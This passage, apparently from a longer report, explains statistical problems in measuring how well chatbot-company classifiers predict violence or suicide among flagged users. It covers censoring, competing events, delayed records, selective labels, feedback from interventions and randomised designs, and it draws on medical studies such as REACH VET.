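Suppose a classifier flagged 40 of 100 future cases, so its true sensitivity is 40 percent. If the evaluator has seen half the events in each group, the raw counts are 20 flagged and 30 unflagged, which still give 40 percent. Censoring that hides the same share of events in both groups therefore distorts precision but not sensitivity. But if the company loses track of flagged people sooner, perhaps because it bans them, the counts might be 10 and 30, and sensitivity would appear to be 25 percent.

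Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017), in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, warn that the simple Kaplan-Meier version is unreliable when censoring depends on the score. A later version allows for this by estimating each person's risk from people with similar scores. A company that bans high scorers would need something like the later version, because its bans make censoring depend on the score.

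### Users who disappear

The accounts in the first example were censored at a time that depended only on the flag's date, which presumably has little to do with how dangerous the person is. Other reasons for losing track of a user may be related to the risk. A user whom the company bans may be more dangerous than one it leaves alone. A user who deletes an account may be hiding something, or may no longer need it. When the reason is related to the risk, the censoring is informative, and the basic Kaplan-Meier estimate is wrong.

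Suppose 200 of the 1,000 flagged people have a 12 percent risk and the other 800 have a 2 percent risk. That makes 24 + 16 = 40 future cases, or 4 percent overall. The company bans the 200 in the first week and loses track of them. The Kaplan-Meier method treats them as having the same risk as those who stayed, so it gives 2 percent. The estimate can also be too high. If 500 of the 1,000 are novelists with no risk who leave as soon as their books are done, all 40 future cases are among the remaining 500, and the estimate is 8 percent.

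A company can still follow what happens to someone after closing their account. If it has a name and birth date, it can search a death register for a person it banned last year. But a company that relies on the account for information loses that source when it bans the user. An evaluation that stopped following the Tumbler Ridge attacker when OpenAI banned her first account would have recorded a few days or weeks without violence and missed the attack.

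Weighting can correct for some of this bias if the evaluator knows how people who leave differ from those who stay. In the protocol for a suicide-prevention trial, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the researchers planned to follow patients for 18 months, or until they left the health system or died from another cause. They also planned to repeat their analysis with weights based on age, sex, race or ethnicity and type of visit, in case these affected who left. A chatbot company could also base its weights on the classifier's score and the reviewers' verdict.

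If the company bans and loses track of everyone above a certain score, weighting cannot help, because nobody similar remains in the data. The evaluator can then only calculate precision under different assumptions about the missing people's risk. With 16 events among the 800 who stayed, overall precision would be 1.8 percent if the missing 200 had half the risk of the others, and 5.6 percent if they had ten times the risk. Publishing that range would be more honest than publishing only the 2 percent observed among those who stayed. The range still doesn't account for whether the ban itself changed what people did.

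### Prison and death

A flagged man who dies in a car crash can no longer attack anyone. His death is a competing event, meaning one that prevents the outcome or changes its probability. The Kaplan-Meier method would treat him as if the study had only lost track of him and he were still as likely to attack as the flagged people who remain alive.

Imprisonment is a less clear case, since a prisoner can still attack a cellmate or die by suicide. Satagopan and colleagues also count events that only lower the risk as competing events, such as the removal of a breast cancer patient's ovaries before she can develop ovarian cancer. An evaluator has to decide in advance which events compete with which outcomes, since prison competes with an attack on a former girlfriend but perhaps not with suicide.

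Suppose flagged people who are not in prison have a 2 percent risk of attacking someone in each half of the year. Of 1,000 flagged people, 20 attack someone in the first half. At the end of June, courts send 300 of the others to prison for unrelated offences. About 14 of the remaining 680 attack someone in the second half, so 3.4 percent of the original group attack someone during the year. Treating the prisoners as ordinary censored cases would give an estimate of 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or almost 4 percent.

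To calculate the risk correctly, the evaluator takes the share of people who have had neither event by the start of each period, multiplies it by the risk of an attack in that period, and adds up the results. Here that share is 68 percent at the start of July, so the total, called the cumulative incidence, is 2 percent + 0.68 × 2 percent = 3.4 percent.

The error can be large when competing events are common. Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, tested a formula for predicting kidney failure on 13,489 Swedish patients, many of whom died before their kidneys failed. When the researchers treated deaths as ordinary censoring, the formula seemed excellently calibrated, but the five-year chances of kidney failure, of death and of neither added up to 120 percent. When they treated deaths as competing events, 58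 percent of the patients in one high-risk group had kidney failure, compared with the 81 percent the formula had predicted.

Most chatbot users are unlikely to die or go to prison within a year, so the correction for them will be small. It matters more for people flagged for violence, some of whom may already be facing trial. The higher, uncorrected figure estimates how many would have attacked if nobody had gone to prison, which would be more useful to know if the company's own referral had put them in prison.

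### Events that nobody has recorded yet

So far we have assumed that the evaluator learns of every event as soon as it happens. In reality, a death has to be registered, and a court may take years to reach a verdict on a killing. An account can therefore have no recorded event either because the event is still to come or because it has happened but has not yet been recorded. Waiting solves both problems, but each needs a different correction.

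Late records make the recent past look safer than it was. *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden* reports that the country's daily count of Covid deaths seemed to be falling on 1 February 2022. Two months later, the missing reports had come in and showed that deaths had been rising. A company that had just released a new classifier could make the same mistake and conclude that its flagged users had become less dangerous.

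The usual correction divides the number of events recorded so far by the share normally recorded by that point. *Rapid mortality surveillance using a national population register to monitor excess deaths* reports that South Africa's national register held about 80 percent of a week's natural deaths by the following Monday. If the register held 800 such deaths that Monday, the estimated total would be 1,000.

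Suicides are likely to take longer to register, since an official may first have to establish how the person died. Suppose ten flagged users die by suicide every month, and the register contains 20 percent of such deaths after one month, 50 percent after three and all of them after a year. It will then show ten deaths for the month a year ago, five for the month three months ago and two for last month. Dividing each count by its expected share gives ten each time. But the estimate for last month is unreliable, because it would be five if the register happened to contain one death and 15 if it contained three.

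The expected shares have to come from the same kind of event in the same place. *Estimation of delay-adjusted all-cause excess mortality in the USA* found that authorities reported an average of 61 percent of deaths within ten days, but four jurisdictions were far slower. The correction should also be checked against later, fuller records. *Excess All-Cause Deaths during Coronavirus Disease Pandemic, Japan, January–May 2020* did this for deaths in February 2020 and found that its early estimate was off by at most five deaths per week in any prefecture.

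When there are very few events, it may be better to end the observation period before the date of the search. An evaluator who searches the register in December could count only deaths up to June, and treat every account as if observation had ended then. This discards six months of follow-up but avoids having to guess how many deaths are missing from the register. For attacks, the evaluator should use the date of the offence, not the date of the verdict, and also record when the company learned of it.

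### Borrowing from advertisers

Online advertisers have the same problem on a much larger scale. Someone who clicks on a shoe advertisement today may buy the shoes in three weeks, but the advertiser wants to update its predictions tonight. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) combines a model of whether a click will ever lead to a purchase with a model of how long the purchase will take. A click without a purchase is then treated as undecided until enough time has passed to count it as a failure.

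Let p be the probability that the event will ever happen, and let S be the share of eventual events that take longer than the time already elapsed. If nothing has happened yet, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that it is still to come = p × S ÷ (1 − p + p × S)

*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling (2022)* reports that in one advertising dataset, 58.7 percent of conversions, such as purchases, came on the first day. If 4 percent of clicks eventually led to a conversion, a click with none on the first day would have a 1.7 percent chance of leading to one later. If 4 percent of flagged people will eventually attack someone, and the delays are exponentially distributed with an average of six months, the probability that a flagged person will attack is still almost exactly 4 percent after one day without an attack. It falls to 2.5 percent after three months without an attack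 and 0.6 percent after a year. If the delays average two years instead, it is still 2.5 percent after a year.

Later versions relax Chapelle's assumptions. The original model used an exponential curve for the delays, and *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction (2018)* learns the shape from the data instead. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, reweight the training examples to allow for purchases that haven't happened yet. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, built a system for the video company Kwai around a simple equation:

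rate within the short window = rate within the long window × share of events that arrive within the short window

If a quarter of the year's attacks come in the first 90 days, a 90-day risk of 1 percent implies a yearly risk of 4 percent. Kwai tested the system on live traffic, where it raised conversions by about 2 percent, and then adopted it fully.

Li and colleagues point out that short-window results alone can't distinguish a low eventual rate of events from a long delay before they happen. Kwai can learn the delays because purchases keep arriving in enormous numbers. A chatbot company might know of a dozen attacks, and it is least likely to have seen those with the longest delays. The advertisers in these systems also report purchases automatically and have no reason to prevent them, whereas attackers don't tell the chatbot company what they have done, and the company has reason to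 prevent attacks.

Even a company with plenty of events could misjudge the delays if its traffic were growing. Suppose half of all attackers act within a month of being flagged and the other half act six months after being flagged. The company flags ten future attackers in January and 40 in July. In July it sees 20 quick attacks from the new group and five slow ones from the old group, so 80 percent of the attacks it sees are quick. TWICE corrects for this by accounting for the number of purchases expected from each earlier group of clicks.

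### Imminent harm, or harm within a year?

None of these methods determines which horizon to use. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* used a 30-day window because its researchers wanted to capture imminent risk. OpenAI says it refers only imminent cases. If a company with that policy counts a flag as correct when an attack follows within a year, it is testing a different and easier claim than that the attack was imminent.

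If the hazard is constant, a 12-month risk of 4 percent means a 30-day risk of about 0.3 percent. Of 1,000 flagged people, about three would have the outcome in the first month and 37 in the other eleven. Such a classifier identifies people who are dangerous in general but does not predict when they will act. Another classifier might also have 40 correct flags per 1,000 within a year, but with 30 of the outcomes in the first month. Both have the same yearly precision, but only the second gives the police a reason to act quickly. A graph of cumulative incidence from the day of the flag would show the difference.

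The evaluator also has to decide which flag to measure the time from. If the classifier flags a man every month for two years and he then attacks someone, the last flag will have come within a month of the attack, even if the flags carried no information about when he would attack. Measuring from the first flag avoids this problem, as does scoring every flag and reporting how many of the earlier ones were not followed by an attack within 30 days.

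### Old outcomes and new classifiers

A company that waits for complete outcomes learns how good its classifier was a year or two ago. Li and colleagues describe the same dilemma in advertising, where recent results are incomplete and waiting to complete them makes them out of date. By the time the 40 events have happened, the company may have replaced the classifier, and the chatbot may prompt users to write different things. OpenAI changed its criteria for referrals in the months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge account, so whatever happens to the other people it considered for referral in June 2025 will be evidence about the old criteria.

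Every stored score therefore needs a label recording the classifier version, the threshold, the chatbot version and the rules the reviewers were using. Without it, an evaluator might credit a new classifier with the old one's successes, or blame it for the effects of a changed threshold. Kwai's system versions its horizon and its definition of a purchase together for a similar reason.

Separating the versions leaves even fewer events for evaluating each one. If the company releases a new classifier every three months, the 1,000 flags become four groups of 250, each with about ten events once follow-up is complete. The interval for each group's event rate would run from about 2 to 7 percent, too wide to show whether any release was better than the last.

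The company can run the old and new versions on the same conversations. If they flag almost the same people, the old version's results are reasonable evidence about the new one. For people that only the new version flags, the company has to begin a new follow-up period to learn the outcomes. It could also run the new version on old conversations whose outcomes are already known, provided it still has them and didn't use them in training, but that would test the new version on how people talked to the old chatbot.

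## What happens to the measurements when the company acts on its own flags?

A company would have trouble measuring its classifier even if it could follow every flagged person for a year without any matching errors. This is because it bans some of these people and reports others to the police, and if those actions work, some of the predicted harm never happens.

### Two risks for each person

Each flagged person has two potential outcomes: Y(0) is what they will do if the company does nothing, and Y(1) is what they will do if it acts. The risk without action is the probability that Y(0) is harmful, and the risk with action is the probability that Y(1) is harmful. The company sees Y(1) for the people it acts on and Y(0) for the rest, so it never sees both for the same person.

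Suppose a company flags 1,000 users, 40 of whom would hurt someone if left alone. It acts on all 1,000 and stops 20 of the 40. The evaluator then counts 20 events and calculates a precision of 2 percent, although the classifier was right about 40 people, or 4 percent. If the company had stopped all 40, the observed precision would be zero, and the recorded outcomes would be the same as if the classifier had flagged 1,000 harmless people.

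Measured sensitivity falls too. If another 60 people hurt someone without being flagged, the classifier found 40 of 100 future cases, but the records show 20 of 80, or 25 percent.

The size of the error depends on how well the interventions work. If they prevent only one attack in 50, as the police visits did in the net-benefit example, about 39 of the 40 attacks still happen and the observed precision is 3.9 percent. So a company can't attribute a poor result to the attacks it prevented unless it has separate evidence that its interventions prevent a lot of harm.

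Most companies act on only some of their flags. Suppose reviewers choose 100 of the 1,000 people, including 24 of the 40 future cases, and acting on them again prevents half of the harm:

| Group | People | Would do harm if left alone | Do harm | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 100 | 24 | 12 | 12% |
| Left alone | 900 | 16 | 16 | 1.8% |
| All flagged | 1,000 | 40 | 28 | 2.8% |

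None of the observed rates is 4 percent. Using only the people left alone makes the estimate worse, because the reviewers have already removed the most dangerous people from that group. The intervention halved the risk people posed, but comparing the first two rows would suggest that it made them almost seven times as dangerous.

Medical models mislead in the same way. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built on the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives an 11 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If her entry is changed to say she doesn't take the medication, the estimate drops to 8 percent. The difference probably arises because doctors prescribe the medication to people who have had high blood pressure, a history the model didn't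 include, and not because the medication raises the risk.

A court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if the judge releases them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the bail example in *The Selective Labels Problem*, and Kleinberg and colleagues also studied bail decisions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which is about predicting heart attacks, relates the problem to verification bias, which affects studies of the PSA test. Researchers are still working on the problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who tested them in a real criminal justice setting.

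A jailed defendant's outcome is obviously missing from the records. The effect of a police visit is easier to overlook, because the flagged person's outcome is recorded but the visit may have changed it.

### Flags that confirm themselves

Acting on a flag can also make a classifier look better than it is, for example when an evaluator counts arrests that the company's own referrals caused. The evaluator can't assume that errors in arrest records cancel out, either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research showing that the gap between arrests and actual offending isn't random.

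Watching flagged people more closely also distorts the measurements. Suppose a classifier is worthless, so that 50 of 1,000 flagged people and 50 of 1,000 unflagged people threaten somebody. Staff recheck the flagged accounts every week, and the police already know some of those users' names. The company learns of 40 threats by flagged people and ten by unflagged people, so the flagged group looks four times as dangerous. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* finds this kind of bias in stop-and-frisk searches, where the police choose whom to check for weapons and drugs, so their records don't represent everyone who carries them. The remedy is to look for outcomes the same way in both groups, preferably in a source whose keepers don't know whom the company flagged, such as a death register.

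An intervention can also cause harm. A ban may take away the only place where a user talks about being suicidal, and a police visit to someone in crisis may end in a shooting. Suppose the company acts on all 1,000 flagged people, prevents 20 of the 40 expected harms, and provokes ten among the other 960. The observed precision is 3 percent, the same as if it had prevented ten and provoked none. If it provoked 20, the observed precision would be 4 percent. That matches the share who would have done harm without intervention, but it would not show that 20 people did harm because the company intervened.

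*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* traces such an error over several years. A model trained on patients from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem cell transplant. Doctors reserve a machine that oxygenates the blood for patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction. When developers retrain the model on newer records, it predicts even lower survival for similar patients because doctors have been denying them the machine.

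A ban may also hide the outcome without changing the risk. If all 40 banned people still cause harm but the company tracks only their accounts, every ban will seem to have worked.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

The damage grows when a company uses the altered outcomes to train its next classifier. Suppose that 100 users a year name a person they hate and say they have bought a gun. If left alone, 20 would attack, but police visits prevent 18 attacks. The next classifier then estimates a 2 percent risk for such messages. If the company acts only on risks above 10 percent, it leaves the next 100 people alone, and 20 attack. A classifier trained on those outcomes estimates a 20 percent risk, so the visits resume.

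Something close to the first half of this cycle happened with a pneumonia model. According to van Geloven and colleagues, the model was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home, and it predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma. Their risk was low because hospitals had been giving them intensive care, which they would have lost if they had been sent home.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that the better a prognostic model and its intervention work, the faster the model seems to deteriorate. Refitting the model to new data may not be the best response, and they recommend including the interventions in the model instead. For a threat classifier, this would mean recording every ban, notice and referral with its date.

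In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a traffic app that can send so many drivers down the fastest road that it becomes the slowest. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if its predictions match the outcomes that follow when people act on them. They also worked out when repeated retraining will settle on such a model.

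In the gun example, neither prediction comes true. If the company predicts 20 percent, the users are visited and 2 percent attack. If it predicts 2 percent, nobody visits them and 20 percent attack. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, the company could predict a 10 percent risk and send the police to a random five in nine of the 100 users. Ten of the 100 would then attack, as predicted. Visiting all 100 would make the prediction wrong but prevent eight more attacks.

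A fall in measured accuracy can mean that an intervention is helping. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this is true for a simple case in which one yes-or-no feature divides people into high and low risk. Suppose nobody was receiving an intervention, and a company starts giving it to the high-risk group. If the area under the ROC curve falls, the intervention helped, because it made that group more like the low-risk group. If the area rises, the intervention did harm. The interpretation reverses if everyone was receiving the intervention and the company withdraws it from the low-risk group. A falling area then means that low-risk people are doing worse without it.

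They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it, acting on it has not changed outcomes. If a company's 4 percent scores are still accurate years after it began referring people with those scores, its referrals may be doing nothing. Both results assume that nothing else changed in the meantime, which is unlikely for a chatbot with new users and new versions every few months.

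### Which risk should the score predict?

"The risk" of a flagged person can mean at least four things. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, calculated all four for a 50-year-old starting dialysis, with a kidney transplant as the intervention:

| Risk within ten years | Dialysis patient | Equivalent for a flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Death if nobody received transplants | 59–62% | Harm if the company never acted |
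| Death under current transplant practice | 43% | Harm under the company's current practice |
| Death before a transplant | 34% | Harm before the company acts |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% | Harm or company action |

The second row is the one needed to forecast next year's number of attacks. Deciding whether to refer a user requires the first row, because the other three are based on the assumption that the company will go on acting as it has in the past. A user might have a low risk under current practice only because the company usually refers people like them.

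A company may need two risk estimates for a user it has already acted on, one with the effect of its action and one without. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) gives the example of a patient who started taking statins. At a later visit, its model estimates the patient's risk of cardiovascular disease at 17.7 percent if doctors had not intervened, and at 13.3 percent if the drug has had its expected effect. A chatbot company could similarly estimate a user's risk with and without a warning it had sent. Trials have measured the effect of statins, but nobody has comparable figures for a chatbot company's warnings.

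Some psychiatrists think critics exaggerate the problem. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the conclusion that prediction models are futile or harmful unless they are causal. They think a clinical model is meant to estimate a patient's probability of an outcome, not the effect of changing a risk factor. That is a fair defence of a model that doctors use to arrange earlier follow-up appointments, particularly if care stays much the same. It is a weaker defence of a classifier whose flags can lead to a police visit, because the visit is meant to change the outcome.

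### Estimating the risk without action

The easiest approach uses records the company already has. An evaluator compares people the company acted on with people it left alone who had similar scores and histories, and weights them so that the two groups match. This works only if the records include every factor that both influenced the reviewer's decision and helps predict harm. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. A chatbot company has an advantage over a court here, because its reviewers decide from text it can store. But a reviewer may notice in that text that a user's brother has taken away the user's gun, and the evaluator may have no variable for that.

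Weighting can't help if the company acted on everyone of a certain kind, just as it couldn't when the company banned and lost track of all its highest scorers. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this usually happens with selective labels, because some cases are so clear that everyone decides them the same way.

A regression discontinuity design makes a fairer comparison, between people who score just below the company's threshold for action and people who score just above it. If the company acts on everyone who scores 80 or more, people who score 79.9 and 80.1 are nearly identical except that it acts only on those who score 80.1. The design assumes that the risk without action changes smoothly around the threshold, and that nothing else changes at 80, such as how closely staff watch the account. If both hold, the risk just below 80 is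 a good estimate of what the risk just above it would have been without action. The comparison gives no direct information about someone who scores 99.

Rare outcomes make even this comparison hard. Suppose 40 of 10,000 people just below the threshold do harm, compared with 30 of 10,000 just above it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four, so the apparent one-quarter reduction in harm is weak evidence that the action worked.

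Companies also move their thresholds and update their classifiers. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) adapted the design to allow for this. An updated model is trained on earlier patients' outcomes, which depend on whether those patients were treated, so one patient's treatment can affect a later patient's score. The researchers therefore calculated what each patient would have scored under every earlier version of the model, and compared patients with similar sets of scores. In one simulation, the threshold rose from 10 to about 18 percent so that a clinic would refer no more than 30 percent of its patients. The researchers estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. A chatbot company could use the same method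 if it kept its old classifiers and the conversations, but it would need many more people because attacks are far rarer than clinic visits.

Comparing reviewers can also help estimate the risk if the company took no action. Suppose the company assigns flags at random, and a strict reviewer refers 30 percent of them while a lenient one refers 10 percent. Of the people whose flags went to the strict reviewer, 0.30 percent later do harm, compared with 0.36 percent for the lenient one. An extra 20 referrals per 100 flags is associated with a drop of 0.06 percentage points. If the same linear trend held down to a reviewer who referred nobody, the risk would be 0.39 percent. Economists have used differences between bail judges in this way, because outcomes under a judge who released almost everyone would show the risk of nearly all defendants.

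The reviewer comparison depends on several assumptions. Flags must be assigned to reviewers at random, so the company can't send the worst cases to its most experienced reviewer. The reviewers must affect outcomes only through referrals, which is false if the strict one also bans more people. The strict reviewer should refer everyone the lenient one would, plus others. Extending the line to zero referrals also assumes that each further referral does the same amount of good. With 10,000 flags per reviewer, the two rates would represent only 30 and 36 events, a difference too small to rely on.

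A company can introduce a new response one country at a time and compare the countries that have it with those still waiting. Suppose the yearly risk among flagged users falls from 4 to 2.5 percent in the first country to get the response, and from 4 to 3.5 percent in a country without it. The estimated effect is a reduction of one percentage point, not 1.5, because the risk fell by half a point without the new response. This assumes that the risk would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. Choosing the order at random makes that assumption safer, though with only a few countries the comparison can still be uneven by chance. The comparison can also mislead if users in the second country read that the company has started calling the police and stop telling the chatbot what they are planning.

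A new classifier can run silently, recording scores that nobody sees. Suppose it flags 1,000 people, 600 of whom the old classifier also flags, and the company acts on those 600 as usual. If eight of the other 400 later do harm, the risk without action in that group is 2 percent. The silent run can't measure that risk for the 600, because the company acted on them. The results also depend on the scores staying secret, because an engineer who looked at the highest ones and called the police would change them.

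When none of these assumptions is believable, the evaluator can still calculate bounds on what the precision would have been without action. Suppose the company flags 1,000 people and acts on 200 of them. Ten of those 200 do harm anyway, as do 16 of the 800 it leaves alone. Without action, anywhere from none to all of the 200 would have done harm, so the precision would have been between 1.6 and 21.6 percent. If we assume that the company's action never provokes harm, the ten would have done harm in any case, and the lower bound rises to 2.6 percent. If we also assume that the action prevents at most three-quarters of the harm, at most 40 of the 200 would have done harm, and the upper bound falls to 5.6 percent.

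*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar trade between assumptions and precision. It gives a range of possible results when the decision-maker may have seen more than the algorithm did. It gives a single answer only if the recorded information accounts for the decisions and every kind of case had some chance of going either way. A company that refers all its most alarming cases doesn't meet the second condition, so an honest evaluator can probably offer only a range.

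### Should a company leave some flags alone on purpose?

The most reliable way to learn what risk flagged people pose when the company doesn't act is to choose some of them at random and take no action on their flags. Random selection makes this group representative of all the flagged people in the experiment.

Hospitals already do this with milder interventions. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) uses a trial in which a Michigan hospital randomly chose which of 1,518 discharged patients would receive a check-in phone call. The hospital was already making such calls, and one aim of the trial was to decide whether to replace its method of predicting readmission. Stopping all the calls would also have allowed an unbiased test, but a pause generally means sending staff home or finding them other work. The university's ethics board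 classed the trial as quality improvement and didn't require patients' consent.

Evaluators normally test a model only on the people who received no intervention. Chen and colleagues also use the people who did. They estimate how likely each patient who got a call was to be readmitted to hospital without one, then weight those patients so that they resemble a group that got no calls. Their method needed 200 patients to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the new model was better, while the ordinary method needed more than 1,000. Simply averaging the results from the two groups is risky, because it can favour a model that gives high scores to people whom the intervention doesn't help. A chatbot company that used this method might be able to leave fewer people without help, but the method depends on good estimates of each person's risk, which are hard to get from a dozen attacks.

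The argument for withholding action is that if nobody knows whether a ban or a police visit does more good than harm, the people left alone may be better off. Nearly all of them are harmless, and they avoid a frightening visit. Without a comparison, the company could keep harming thousands of people for years. Doctors accept this reasoning when they test a new drug against the existing treatment.

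The main objection to withholding action at random is that some flags create a duty to rescue. Suppose a man writes that he will kill his former wife on Friday, and a random number generator puts him in the group that the company leaves alone. She hasn't agreed to the experiment, and she can't, because she doesn't know about it. A patient in a drug trial accepts a risk to themselves, but here much of the risk falls on someone else. Not knowing whether police visits help on average would be a poor excuse for not warning her.

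The strength of this duty depends on what the company knows about the particular person. If someone has made a specific threat against a named woman, the duty is very strong, and I don't think any gain in knowledge would justify deciding at random whether to act. If the company has a score that means a 0.8 percent risk, it knows much less. It has no identifiable victim to warn, and acting on the score would affect about 125 harmless people for every future case.

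A compromise is to randomise only the doubtful cases. In a tie-breaker design, people with the highest scores always get the intervention, those with the lowest never do, and those in between are assigned at random. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the idea to a 1969 paper by Campbell and mentions a university that used it to offer remedial English to new students. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) treats the width of the middle band as adjustable, from no band, which gives an ordinary threshold comparison, to wider bands, which add more randomisation. A chatbot company could have people read the flags before randomising and remove anyone who seems to be in immediate danger or a danger to someone else. The result would then apply only to the people who remained, and the evaluator would have to extrapolate to the most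 alarming cases.

Even then, a trial of police referrals would be slow. If people in the middle band have a 1 percent risk and a referral halves it, the company would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. At OpenAI's recent rate of slightly more than 200 referrals a quarter, making 4,700 referrals would take almost six years, even if every referral were part of the trial.

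Another compromise is to choose at random between two active responses, such as banning the user or sending a warning followed by a conversation with a trained counsellor. Everyone gets a response, so the objection from rescue is weaker. But if 3 percent of the banned users and 2 percent of the warned users later do harm, the company learns only that the warning and conversation worked better than the ban. If the risk without action was 4 percent, both responses reduced it, but if it was 2 percent, the bans raised it. The company must also follow both groups equally well, and banned users are harder to follow.

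A company with too few reviewers to read every flag could estimate how often flagged people do harm when it doesn't act, while still acting on just as many flags. For example, a team that can read 600 of the 900 flags it receives each day could read the 300 with the highest scores and a random 300 of the other 600. The unread flags would then be a random half of the lower-scoring group, and there would be about 109,500 of them in a year. If each belonged to a different person and 0.1 percent of those people did harm, the company could expect about 110 events. Provided it could learn the outcomes, it could then put the risk without action for this group between roughly 0.08 and 0.12 percent.

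A drawback of the lottery is that reviewers would sometimes read a lower-scoring flag while a higher-scoring one went unread. Critics could also object that the company chooses to be short of reviewers, because it could hire five more and read every flag. If it did, the lottery would no longer serve to ration reviewers' time, and the company would again have to justify leaving a flag unread as it would any other decision to withhold help.

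## Has acting on such predictions prevented harm?

An accurate flag prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it and the action works. The amount of harm a programme prevents is the product of four numbers:

harm prevented = future cases × share flagged × share of those reached × share of their harm that the response prevents

On the invented service with 100 million accounts, the classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 people who will seriously hurt someone or themselves. If the response reaches 60 percent of those 800 and prevents a fifth of the harm they would have done, it prevents 96 of the 1,000 cases. Raising the classifier's sensitivity from 80 to 90 percent would increase the number prevented to 108, while doubling the share of harm prevented among the people reached, from a fifth to two fifths, would increase it to 192.

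Researchers have worked much harder on prediction than on the response. By late 2021, they had published 167 models for predicting suicide and self-harm. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) knew of no randomised trial of a system that acts on such a model before their own, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*.

### Veterans with the highest scores

The largest programme of this kind is REACH VET, which the US Veterans Health Administration introduced nationally in 2017. Every month, a model scores everyone who has used the service in the past two years and flags the top 0.1 percent at each facility. A coordinator alerts each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and tries to contact the patient. The two may then write a safety plan or arrange closer follow-up.

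McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 patients. Patients often enter the top tier after a very bad few months, and many would have improved anyway, so the researchers couldn't rely on comparing each patient's health before and after the flag. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find patients the programme would have picked if it had existed. They also followed patients who scored just below the cut-off, both before and after the programme began.

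The table shows how the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after it, in percentage points:

| Risk group | With the programme, 2017–2018 | Before the programme, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | −10 | −7 |
| Next 0.2% | −4 | −3 |
| Difference | −6 | −4 |

The share fell by ten points among patients in the programme and by seven points among similar patients whom nobody had contacted because of a score, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the programme's effect. After subtracting the change in the comparison group, the estimated effect was two points, or five when the researchers also adjusted for age and sex.

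This is the best evidence that acting on a suicide model has changed what patients do, but it isn't conclusive. Adjusting for age and sex alone more than doubled the effect, which is surprising. The groups' trends also differed slightly before anyone entered the programme. The figures include only attempts that staff documented. McCarthy and colleagues point out that clinicians who watch patients more closely will probably notice more attempts, in which case the true reduction would be larger.

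The programme changed the care patients received. Among top-tier patients without a recent safety plan, 16.8 percent got one within six months, compared with 12.8 percent before the programme. Patients also missed slightly fewer appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions.

The study found no sign that the programme reduced deaths. In the top tier, 84 of 30,288 patients (0.28 percent) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25 percent) before the programme. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) extended the study to patients flagged up to June 2021 and followed them for as long as two years. They again found no association with suicide or with deaths from all causes. They suggest that the programme may do less for the kinds of patients who die by suicide, who are more often older men and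 tend to use more lethal methods than those who survive an attempt.

Many patients never got the full programme. Staff reached only 32 percent of those flagged near the start, and 61 percent by December 2018. Even a perfect response to the flags could have prevented few of the service's suicides, because the model misses about 98 percent of patients who die by suicide, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*.

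Randomising the rollout of REACH VET would have shown more clearly whether it prevented harm. But *Learning health systems* reports that the national rollout had already begun when researchers designed an evaluation, so they compared ways of supporting sites that were slow to adopt it. A chatbot company that launches an alert everywhere on the same day also loses the chance to randomise.

### A trial that found more self-harm

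Patients can also identify themselves as at risk by answering a question. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) studied 18,882 adults at four American health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. The trial randomly assigned them to usual care or to an offer of one of the two programmes.

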